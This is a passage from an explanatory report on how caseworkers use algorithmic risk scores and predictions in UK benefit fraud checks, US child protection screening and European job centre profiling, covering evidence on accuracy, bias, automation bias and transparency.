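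DWP could test whether the model finds errors better than the current rules by choosing some claims with the model, some with the rules and some at random, then giving them all to the same agents without telling them how each claim was chosen. It already reviews some claims at random. The test would need to use the same definition of an error for all three groups. It would also need to include the current rules, because a model can do better than random selection and still be no better than the rules it replaces.

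DWP would also have to decide beforehand what "better" means. Suppose that in 1,000 reviews each, the rules find 200 errors averaging £500 and the model finds 150 errors averaging £1,000. The model recovers £150,000, compared with £100,000 for the rules, but sends 50 more people with correct claims through a review. DWP should publish both results, along with the underpayments found, the payments suspended on correct claims, and the same figures for each group of claimants. It should also count decisions that it later reverses.

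DWP can detect some errors without a predictive model. It overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of claimants' income from other benefits. It often classes this as the claimant's mistake, although its own records show which benefits the person receives. The National Audit Office has disagreed with that classification for years and says better use of DWP's own data could prevent much of the loss.

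### How much secrecy fraud prevention needs

DWP has long argued that openness would help fraudsters. A minister gave that reason in June 2023 for not publishing details of the advances model, in an answer reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2023). In early 2024 DWP analysed the model's fairness but published only its conclusion that there were no "immediate concerns". The analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request, found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

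The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, asked DWP in January 2025 to share the results. DWP briefed the committee's members in private that June and published the newer analysis in July. That decision to publish weakens DWP's earlier argument that releasing such results would make the model less effective.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the exact threshold and the details that raise a score. DWP faces organised criminals as well as individuals, and someone who sends hundreds of false requests could use this information to stay below the threshold. The argument is much weaker for error rates, because knowing that 78% of referrals are wrong, for instance, would not tell anyone how to avoid being referred.

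DWP withheld 17 fields from its transparency record. Some cover the model's design, which may be worth protecting, but others cover how often DWP uses the model and whether the training data are complete and representative. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* had already reported, from internal documents, that the model scores almost a million requests a year. Selman points out that people refused information under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator, but that the transparency standard has no such route.

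DWP is no more open about its case reviews. The thread *‘There will always be a human intervention’ ... in targeted case reviews* on *rightsnet*, a forum for welfare advisers, discusses two data protection assessments that DWP released. DWP blacked out all of one section in the first assessment, and all but the sentence quoted in the thread's title in the second.

Confidential scrutiny is a possible compromise. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, visited DWP and saw classified information about the advances model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage. The first finding is useful, but other data can stand in for nationality. The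 second is hard to reconcile with DWP's figure of 2.27, unless the disparity falls entirely on people from outside the EU or retraining has removed it. Outsiders cannot check either explanation because the evidence is secret.

### Child benefit stopped on travel records

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made a simpler and more damaging mistake in 2025. It stopped child benefit payments to parents whose travel records suggested they had left the country. The government hoped to save £350 million over five years. Polish Express, citing the Guardian, reports that HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 parents.

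| Outcome when the figures came out | Parents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the benefit | 17,048 | 72% |
| Not entitled | just over 1,100 | about 5% |
| Case still open | more than 5,500 | about 23% |

Among the cases that HMRC had settled, about 94% of suspensions were wrong. Even if every open case had turned out to be fraud, nearly three in four of all suspensions would have been wrong.

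One parent lost the benefit over a flight that the family did not take because their child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another lost it because the records did not show her return from a trip abroad to collect her husband's remains. Before the money stopped, nobody checked whether the families had left Britain for good. HMRC also collects income tax through employers' payrolls, so it could have looked for a current job in Britain instead of making parents prove that they had done nothing wrong.

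As with Robodebt, the problem was what officials inferred from the data. A missing return flight is a reason to ask whether someone came back, but HMRC treated it as proof that they had not. The advances model may also be wrong about most of the people it refers, but DWP reviews their cases before refusing an advance.

DWP is starting to use similar clues from banks. In October 2026 it issued the first notice requiring banks to flag benefit claimants who may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad too long. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* says that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and that staff will investigate further where necessary. The effect on claimants will depend largely on whether their payments continue in the meantime.

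### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. If a significant decision is solely automated, the person affected has the rights that the ICO lists, including the right to human intervention.

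This closes the loophole that Green found in many older policies, where a nominal human role was enough. But the Act does not specify how much time, information or authority the person needs, and the ICO's draft guidance on reviewers only partly does so.

A caseworker who examines a request for an advance without seeing its score probably meets the test of meaningful human involvement. HMRC would find it much harder to argue that a person was meaningfully involved if it suspended child benefit before anyone had looked at the family's circumstances.

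The test concerns decisions, however, and selecting someone for a check may not count as a significant decision, even if it delays their payment. Unequal selection is therefore mainly a matter for equality law, which may require DWP to justify a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. DWP has not collected enough data on sex, religion and ethnic origin to know whether the advances model disadvantages groups defined by these characteristics.

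## Child protection screening in the United States: what social workers do with risk scores

Child protection staff in several American counties see a risk score before the agency decides whether to investigate a family, whereas British caseworkers who check requests for benefit advances never see the score behind a referral. Researchers have compared the American agencies' decisions with the scores, examined the children's hospital records and transcribed staff meetings.

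American child protection agencies take about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, involving a tenth of the country's children, according to Grimon and Mills (2026) in *Better Together*. Many callers are teachers, doctors or police officers, who must report by law. Agencies cannot visit every family, so staff have to decide within minutes whether to investigate, based on the caller's account and the family's records. If they decide not to investigate, the family may never learn that anyone called. If they do investigate, a social worker visits the home, and in extreme cases the agency places the child in foster care.

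Screening mistakes do harm whether workers dismiss a report they should have investigated or investigate a family needlessly. In California, most children whom the agency confirmed as victims for the first time had already been the subject of a report that it didn't investigate. But an investigation can traumatize an innocent family, and about 37% of American children go through one before adulthood. Among Black children the share is over half, twice that of white children, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of research in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

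### What the score predicts

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Its designers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, later built similar tools for counties in Colorado. All of these tools give each child a score from 1 to 20.

The Colorado score estimates how likely officials are to remove the child from home within two years. In the version that Grimon and Mills studied, the designers trained the model on about 500,000 records of earlier reports. It uses several hundred facts, mainly about the household's past dealings with child protection. It leaves out race, ethnicity, disability and the allegation the caller has just made.

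The scale is easy to misread because the chance of removal does not rise in proportion to the score. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the chance was under 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. About six in seven children with a score of 15 stay at home, though the score could be mistaken for a 75% chance of removal.

The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool, used until November 2018, combined two models. One predicted removal from home within two years if staff investigated the report, and the other predicted a new report within two years if they did not. Staff saw the highest score any child in the report received on either model. If a child scored 18 or more on the removal model, the tool flagged the report, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

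Removal from the home is an imperfect measure of harm. Officials decide whether to remove a child, so a model trained to predict removal learns from what earlier officials noticed and how they judged it. If nobody discovered that a child was suffering, the data show a child who stayed safely at home. A high score can also help make its own prediction come true by prompting the investigation that leads to a removal. Nor does the score measure how much a visit would help, so a family that investigators saw last month may score very high but gain little from another visit.

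Still, the score is related to harm. Grimon and Mills compared it with hospital records that the designers had not used. Among children whose scores staff could not see, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A computer fault let researchers test whether staff follow wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero instead of the true value, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that staff saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores they should have seen. They excluded reports that staff had to investigate by law.

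Staff often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations were mostly worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

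Staff also overrode many high scores. They investigated only 66% of flagged reports, even though leaving one uninvestigated required a supervisor's approval. Of the reports flagged by mistake, they investigated 57%.

The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that social workers did take the tool into account. It uses a more robust statistical method and a slightly different set of reports. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that deserved a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for other reports.

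The evidence that staff resist scores that are too high is weaker than it looks from the 57% figure. In the later analysis, only 41 reports carried a mistaken flag, and staff seem to have investigated them more often than comparable reports without one (p = 0.02, above the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01). These investigations also appear to have led to services less often. If the effect is real, it is automation bias, and it arose where disagreeing with the tool took extra effort.

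The results also do not show that anyone noticed the wrong scores. The fault affected some kinds of case more than others, and those cases may have been more alarming in ways that were clear from the call. Staff could hear the allegation and open the family's real records, so they could reach a sensible decision without suspecting that the score was wrong. That works just as well for the child, provided staff keep reading the records.

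*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced child protection staff in Allegheny County made decisions closer to the risk scores than senior colleagues who had learned the job before the tool existed. Following a score closely is harmless when the score is right, but an agency with high turnover could gradually lose the staff best able to notice when it is wrong.

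### The gap between Black and white children

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions in Allegheny County with what would have happened if the tool alone had decided, with every score of 15 or more leading to an investigation. The share of children investigated would then have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

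The county then supplied corrected data, partly because the identification numbers in the old files had sometimes mixed up different children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the new data.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
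|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison exaggerates what staff contributed, because the hypothetical rule would have selected about 59% of the Black and white children in these data for investigation, whereas staff investigated about 47%. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids this problem by assuming the tool selects as many reports as staff did. The tool would have selected 66% of the reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, while staff selected 62% and 53%. Staff discretion still narrowed the gap, from 15 percentage points to 9.

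The racial gap was smaller under staff than under the tool alone because staff gave the score only part of the weight in their decisions. Cheng and colleagues' interviews give some support to the view that staff recognised and corrected a bias in the tool, since staff described weighing the whole situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. But staff were not neutral either. Before the tool arrived, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high for reports involving a Black child as for other reports with the same score, and the tool made no clear difference to this.

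City Journal's *Big Data Can Save Kids*, an opinion piece defending the tool, argues that it is strange to assess the algorithm alone, since officials never use it without human input. That is a fair objection to anyone who presents the 17.9 points as the tool's actual effect. Assessing the algorithm alone still matters, because some critics fear that an agency short of money will one day automate the decision.

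Judging the tool's effect in practice requires comparing what staff did before and after it arrived. The racial gap in who was investigated narrowed only slightly, from 7.8 to 7.1 points in the corrected data. An evaluation commissioned by the county found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy. Rittenhouse (2026), writing with two of the tool's developers, concludes that the tool reduced the gaps in both investigations and removals from home.

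The evidence on whether the tool or staff made more accurate decisions is weaker. In the original data, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes that the tool was built to predict. In the corrected data, staff did better, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate. They also point out that staff were trying to do something other than predict those outcomes.

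### A randomised trial in Colorado

Before-and-after comparisons cannot easily separate a tool's effect from other changes, so Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports, and they investigated about 30%. The teams could look up risk scores only for families in one randomly chosen group. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, so some families' scores remained hidden throughout the trial.

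Staff did not have to use the score and were free to decide as they wished. Their notes show that they consulted it for at least 73% of the children in the group with scores.

Grimon and Mills measured harm independently of the agency by following the children in statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment and averaged them into an index. The table shows the main results for the group with scores.

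| Outcome | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions for injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with confirmed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

Injury admissions fell from about 17 per 100 children to 13, but the size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of roughly 43% to a rise of 2%. All six kinds of visit became less common, which is encouraging, but none of the six changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The change in the index that combines them is significant, though only just. The researchers had named the index's six components in advance, but not how they would combine them. They had not planned the comparison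 of the worst 1% either, where the difference amounts to about 20 fewer children with extreme levels of harm.

The claims about Black children need more caution because the trial included only 170 of them, 3.6% of the sample. Without the score, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children at similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. An effect that large would be remarkable, but some of the groups compared may have contained as few as 23 children, perhaps from a dozen families. Across all Black children, the score lowered the investigation rate by about 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise.

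Differences in harm between groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex or income also seemed to shrink by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command.

The trial is part of a research programme led by two of the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, whose centre supplied the scores and the record of which families were in which group. This is a reason for people with no connection to the tool to repeat the trial. Three safeguards limited how much the connection could have distorted the results. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance, Princeton University's health centre funded it, and the hospital records came from outside the agency.

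### How a score can help when staff do not follow it

The trial's most surprising result is that staff in both groups investigated children at almost the same rate whatever their risk score. The total number of investigations did not change either, so it is unclear how the score could have prevented any injuries.

An invented example shows how. An agency receives 100 reports and can investigate 30. Twelve of the children are in danger.

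| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 50 |
| Children in danger | 8 | 4 |
| Investigations, with or without the tool | 15 | 15 |
| Children in danger whom staff reach without the tool | 4 | 2 |
| Children in danger whom staff reach with the tool | 6 | 3 |

Staff investigate 30% of both high-scoring and low-scoring reports, before and after they get the tool. With the tool, they reach nine of the twelve children instead of six, because they choose better among reports with similar scores. Anyone who looked only at scores and decisions would miss this improvement and conclude that staff ignored the scores.

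If staff pick the right families to investigate, fewer of the children they leave alone should come to harm. Something like this seems to have happened in Colorado. Among children whose families were not investigated, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the group without. The investigators were not told the scores during their standard procedure, so the difference in injuries probably comes from which families the teams chose.

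The score summarises a family's history, which staff would otherwise have to piece together from old records, so it may have left them more time to ask what had changed. When the score was available, the teams' notes were about 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 6.5% more likely to use words that place events in time, such as "new" or "prior". This pattern is suggestive at best, because Grimon and Mills chose these words with the tool in mind. More tellingly, the benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

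The number itself may not have mattered much. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any score would have reminded staff to think about a family's history. A trial that gave one group the score and another a plain summary of the record would help show whether the number matters. The answer would be useful to agencies because a summary would be easier for staff to check.

### What the algorithm might have done alone

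The law did not allow the trial to include a group in which the algorithm determined which children were investigated, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They took the group whose scores had been hidden from staff, ranked the children by score, and assumed that the top 30% would be investigated.

Where staff and the algorithm agreed, the researchers used hospital records to see how the child fared. Where staff had investigated a case that the algorithm would not have selected, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. This favours the algorithm, because some of those visits probably helped. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit reduces harm.

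Staff with the score did better than the simulated algorithm under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation. That may well be true, given how generous the assumptions were, but the simulation cannot establish it. The evidence on fairness is firmer because it does not depend on guesses about the benefits of a visit. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it.

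The researchers also considered whether the agency should require staff to investigate children with the highest scores. When staff could not see the scores, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered far more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. When staff could see the scores, the difference was 0.1 standard deviations. A mandatory rule would therefore have added little, because staff who were free to disagree with the score had already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch.

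### Meetings in Douglas County

Douglas County, also in Colorado, tested a tool from the same designers in a trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. Staff with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, according to the summary in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). Grimon and Mills report that the trial also found slightly shorter discussions but was too small to detect effects on children. The trial assigned the score to teams for a day at a time, so a family reported twice could have a score on one occasion but not the other.

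The Douglas County researchers also filmed meetings soon after the tool was introduced. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They first reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, discussed the case and reached an initial view. Teams with access to the score looked it up only after that.

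When a score matched their own view, staff felt reassured and moved on. Mid-range scores meant little to anyone, and one caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number". Staff never discussed the percentage chance of removal, which was on the same screen and might have made mid-range scores more useful.

When a high or low score contradicted their view, staff usually discounted it, arguing that the tool gave too much weight to old events or did not take the new allegation into account. These were often good reasons. In one case with a score of 19, the concerns about the parents' drug use were old and the agency had already investigated them. But a team that can always find a reason to discount the score will learn nothing from it. Some of the reasons were also guesses, as when staff assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although this tool did not use criminal records.

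Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided against investigating a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but reversed that decision because the score was 16. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were handling an earlier report about a child who might have been sexually abused. These two cases should be compared only with the reports where the team had a score to react to, which excludes many of the 207.

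Unlike hospital data, the transcripts show how people reason in a real meeting. But they come from one county, early in its use of the tool, and staff knew that researchers were watching.

### Why the counties differ

Staff in Allegheny shifted their investigations towards cases with high scores. Staff in the larger Colorado trial did not, yet children there seem to have benefited. In Douglas County, the score rarely changed anything that researchers could observe. The tools are too similar to explain much of the difference between these results, so it makes sense to look first at how staff used them.

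| | Allegheny | Colorado trial | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A caseworker recommends, a supervisor decides | A team of about five | A team |
| When staff see the score | After the recommendation, before the decision | After hearing the report, before the discussion | After the discussion and an initial view |
| Special rule for high scores | Supervisor must approve leaving a flagged report uninvestigated | None | None |

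When teams saw the score could explain much of the difference between the two Colorado counties. In the larger trial, the team saw it early enough for it to shape their discussion. In Douglas County, the team had already decided, so the score could only confirm or challenge the decision, and people tend to defend a view they have just agreed on. Asking staff to judge a case before they see the score is a common recommendation against automation bias, but it may also reduce the score's benefit.

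Allegheny's flag can explain only part of the shift towards high scores there, because staff investigated reports just as often when a computer fault kept a deserved flag off the screen. Most of those reports still had fairly high scores, and the tool may also have taught staff to take a family's history more seriously in general.

The results may also differ less than they appear to. Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions in Douglas County, and took this to confirm that the scores did not lead staff to reconsider. But Grimon and Mills found equally little association in a trial where outcomes improved. Nobody has shown that the Douglas County tool failed to protect children, because the trial there could not measure whether it did.

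The remaining possible explanation is chance. The larger trial's main results are close to the threshold for statistical significance, and such results often overstate the true effect. Another trial of similar design, in a county with more Black families, would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

### Conditions that may help staff use a score well

Staff in all three counties had information that the tool did not. They could see the new allegation and look up the records behind the score. A caseworker in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, had to find evidence for a suspicion that nobody had explained. The agency in the larger Colorado trial chose to limit the tool's information, partly to remind staff that their own work still mattered.

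Before the trial, staff worked through training examples in which the score should not determine the decision. The law requires an investigation into a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even though a child with no record may have a low score. A child with a long record may have a high score, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool only summarised history. Douglas County gave its staff three hours of training on the same limits, but some admitted that they had not read the materials, and others did not know what the score meant.

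Team discussion may also help. In the Colorado trial, larger teams improved more on some measures of fairness, although the agency did not assign team sizes at random. A group has more chances to notice that a score does not fit the allegation, but it can also find reasons to dismiss an inconvenient score, as the Douglas County transcripts show.

Staff were also allowed to disagree with the scores. In the trial they faced no penalty for ignoring the score, and in Allegheny they could override a flag with a supervisor's approval. But the mistaken flags there suggest that a small obstacle can make staff more compliant. In Douglas County, which had no such rule, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score.

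No study has randomly varied any one of these conditions while keeping everything else the same. The evidence is good enough for an agency to copy the whole arrangement, but it does not show which parts the agency could safely leave out.

### Whether better screening is enough

By 2021, 26 states had considered predictive analytics, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Many critics would object to these tools even if they worked perfectly. The paper describes families who live under excessive surveillance and face arbitrary decisions, and argues that these patterns become part of the tools. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, whom Cheng and colleagues quote, attributes the disproportionate number of Black children under state supervision to discrimination by child welfare agencies and to racist institutions in wider society.

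On this view, a fairer way of choosing whom to investigate leaves the main injustice in place. A Black family may face a slightly lower risk of a needless visit, but the agency still investigates over half of all Black children. Another critic, Abdurahman, objects even to asking whether the Allegheny tool produces fair outcomes, because doing so means taking the system around it for granted. Models also tend to have more data on poor families. The first version of Allegheny's tool used data on public assistance, which wealthier families do not claim, though the county dropped these data in the next version.

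*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that many agencies believe better use of data could significantly improve decisions, and that in earlier research some families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses. Allegheny also did more than the Dutch tax authority to assess its tool, commissioning an ethical analysis before launch and an independent evaluation afterwards.

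The best reply to the critics is that as long as calls come in, staff have to choose which families to investigate, and a poor choice can leave a child in danger. If the Colorado results hold up, the score spared some children serious injury without a net increase in investigations. Critics who want a smaller system still have a reason to care about that result.

But the trial took the number of investigations as given, so it cannot show whether 30% of reports was the right share to investigate, or whether spending the same money on housing or childcare would have protected more children. Douglas County has since cut its investigation rate, by 8 to 10% between 2020 and 2025, as the agency tackled the over-reporting of families of colour. A risk score could not have shown the need for this change, because it only ranks families who have already been reported.

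## Job centres in Switzerland, Poland and Austria: predictions and caseworkers' incentives

In the larger Colorado child protection trial, staff were free to ignore the risk score, and children seem to have benefited from its use. Caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg were also free to ignore a prediction of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, but they responded by giving more attention to the people who, according to the prediction, needed it least.

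Employment services call this kind of prediction "profiling" and mostly use it to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early enough to help them. The main evidence on how caseworkers respond to it comes from *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), which analyses an experiment that Fribourg ran in 2013 and 2014.

### The Fribourg experiment

A Swiss caseworker usually meets a new job seeker within two or three weeks of registration. The caseworker then decides how often to meet, how many job applications to require, whether to assign a training or work programme, and whether to impose a sanction if the job seeker breaks the rules.

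In the experiment, after the first meeting with a job seeker, caseworkers answered questions about the person's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and forecast how many days the person would be unemployed. Software made its own prediction from the answers and administrative records, about 250 variables in all. It then showed that prediction, on a coloured scale, for a random half of each caseworker's job seekers. The sample was 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Every caseworker had people in both halves, so differences between strict and lenient caseworkers cannot explain the results.

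The software's predictions were poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. Both were too optimistic, the caseworkers by 82 days on average and the software by 65. Arni and Körtner count about 60% of the predictions as helpful, meaning that the prediction and the true duration were both longer or both shorter than the caseworker's forecast. But two-thirds would pass this test if the forecast, the prediction and the true duration were unrelated numbers drawn from the same range. This is because a prediction fails only when the caseworker's forecast lies between it and the true duration.

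### More effort for the easy cases

About three months later, caseworkers gave a second forecast for 1,174 of the job seekers. They had changed their minds about many people in both halves after getting to know them. Seeing a prediction of 90 days or less led caseworkers to shorten their forecast by about 24 days more than they otherwise would have, though this estimate is rough. Seeing a prediction of more than 180 days lengthened it by only about three days, although the canton had hoped that long predictions would alert caseworkers to risks they were underestimating.

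The table shows how the results changed when caseworkers could see the prediction, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Predicted 90 days or less | Predicted 91–180 days | Predicted over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meeting within 30 days | +5.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| In work within 3 months | +6.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| In work within 12 months | +5.0 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

Roughly one job seeker in five had a second meeting within 30 days, so an extra 5.9 percentage points is a substantial change. The difference between short and mid-range predictions is statistically significant for meetings (p < 0.01) and for finding work within three months (p < 0.05), but not for finding work within a year. People with short predictions seem to have found jobs sooner, but it is unclear whether more of them found one in the end. Later earnings and the share who became unemployed again were about the same in both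 groups.

Arni and Körtner also measured sanctions, programme places and the number of job applications caseworkers required, but none of these clearly varied with the predicted length of unemployment. Testing four measures makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance, but the result for meetings is strong enough to remain significant after a simple correction for this.

A more serious problem is that caseworkers may have made time for the extra meetings by seeing other people later, possibly people in the half without predictions. If so, the comparison between the halves exaggerates the effect. The people at high risk of long-term unemployment, for whom the canton had set up the scheme, did not measurably benefit.

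### How a prediction becomes a benchmark

Arni and Körtner attribute the result to how supervisors judge caseworkers. Swiss job centres have a performance index. Half of it depends on how many days of benefit they pay, and the rest on long-term unemployment, people who use up their benefits, and people who return to the job centre. In an earlier survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% discussed performance measures with their supervisors but had no formal targets.

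When a job seeker is still unemployed after eight months, a supervisor who has no prediction cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. If the file contains a prediction of 60 days of unemployment, the case looks easy and the delay looks like the caseworker's fault. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame will therefore work harder on cases with short predictions and less hard on cases with long ones, since nobody will be surprised if those people are still looking for work after eight months.

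In the simpler version of their model, the supervisor tolerates a duration of κ × p, where p is the prediction and κ is the supervisor's leniency. The caseworker expects the person to take b days without extra help, and effort e, between 0 and 1, shortens this to b(1 − e). To stay within the limit, the caseworker needs:

e ≥ 1 − κp/b

With κ = 1, a caseworker who expects 120 days and sees a prediction of 90 has to shorten the spell by 25%. If the prediction is 150, no extra effort is needed. But if the caseworker expects 300 days and the prediction is 90, the spell would have to shrink by 70%, which is probably too unlikely to be worth attempting. The model therefore implies that caseworkers will respond most when the prediction is short and they already think the person has good prospects.

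The data partly fit the model. Early second meetings rose by about 13 percentage points where both the caseworker and the software expected 90 days or less. They rose by only about 6 points where the software expected 90 days or less but the caseworker expected more than 180. They did not rise where the software expected 90 days or less and the caseworker's forecast was between 90 and 180 days, which the model does not explain.

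In the half without predictions, caseworkers were no more likely to arrange an early second meeting with someone they expected to find work quickly. This means that cream-skimming, the economists' term for favouring easy cases, can't fully explain why caseworkers favoured them in the half with predictions. If caseworkers just preferred easy cases, perhaps because those clients are more pleasant or because quick successes look good, they would have favoured them in both halves, relying on their own forecasts when they had no predictions.

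This is good evidence against a general habit of favouring easy cases, but it does not prove that fear of blame was the cause. Arni and Körtner assume that supervisors took the predictions into account, but have no record of what supervisors looked at or said. Caseworkers might also have wanted to concentrate on easy cases all along, but lacked the confidence in their own forecasts to do so until the predictions gave them a second opinion. A trial could test these two explanations by showing some predictions only to the caseworker and others to the supervisor as well. If effort shifts just as much when the supervisor cannot see the prediction, fear of blame is not the reason.

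It is also hard to say how caseworkers would respond to a current system, because the experiment covered one canton more than ten years ago and its predictions were almost useless. If the model were more accurate, staff might take it more seriously and give more help to people predicted to be unemployed for a long time, or they might feel more pressure from predictions of short unemployment. The way Fribourg introduced the tool may also have affected how caseworkers responded. They found the questionnaire cumbersome and largely refused to fill it in until supervisors made it almost compulsory, and they would have realised from this that their supervisors cared about it.

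An agency can still learn from the result because it controls its performance measures. Arni and Körtner contrast Fribourg with research on bail, where following an algorithm's recommendation protected judges from blame. A prediction of an outcome doesn't protect a caseworker when the outcome is worse than predicted. Before giving caseworkers predictions, an agency should therefore decide whether supervisors will see the predictions and whether they may use them to judge caseworkers' performance.

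### Poland's three profiles

Poland tied the help a person could get much more closely to their profile. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles from 2014 to 2019. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, the system scored each piece of data from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile.

The interview left little room for individual circumstances. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. Staff had to choose one of 22 answers to describe the main obstacle to a person returning to work. About 2% of unemployed people ended up in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

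People assigned to the third profile had the least chance of help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Many still complained under general administrative law.

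Staff could change the profile that the computer had assigned, but they rarely did. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, so staff who left profiles unchanged probably didn't always do so because they agreed with them.

The procedure may help to explain this. The clerk who could overrule the profile had just entered the answers, so changing it meant contradicting a result they had helped to produce. A clerk who disliked the likely result could also have picked a different answer from the list during the interview, which would have given the job seeker a different profile with no override on record.

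Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the ground that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The challenge did not depend on how staff used their discretion. The scheme ended in 2019, after what GISWatch calls a successful human rights intervention.

### Austria's employment algorithm

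In Austria, litigation over whether staff had real discretion lasted five years. The Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016, tested it from the end of 2018, and planned to make it compulsory for advisers in January 2021.

AMAS calculated the probability that someone would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, lists the ten kinds of data it used:

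- age group, sex and nationality group
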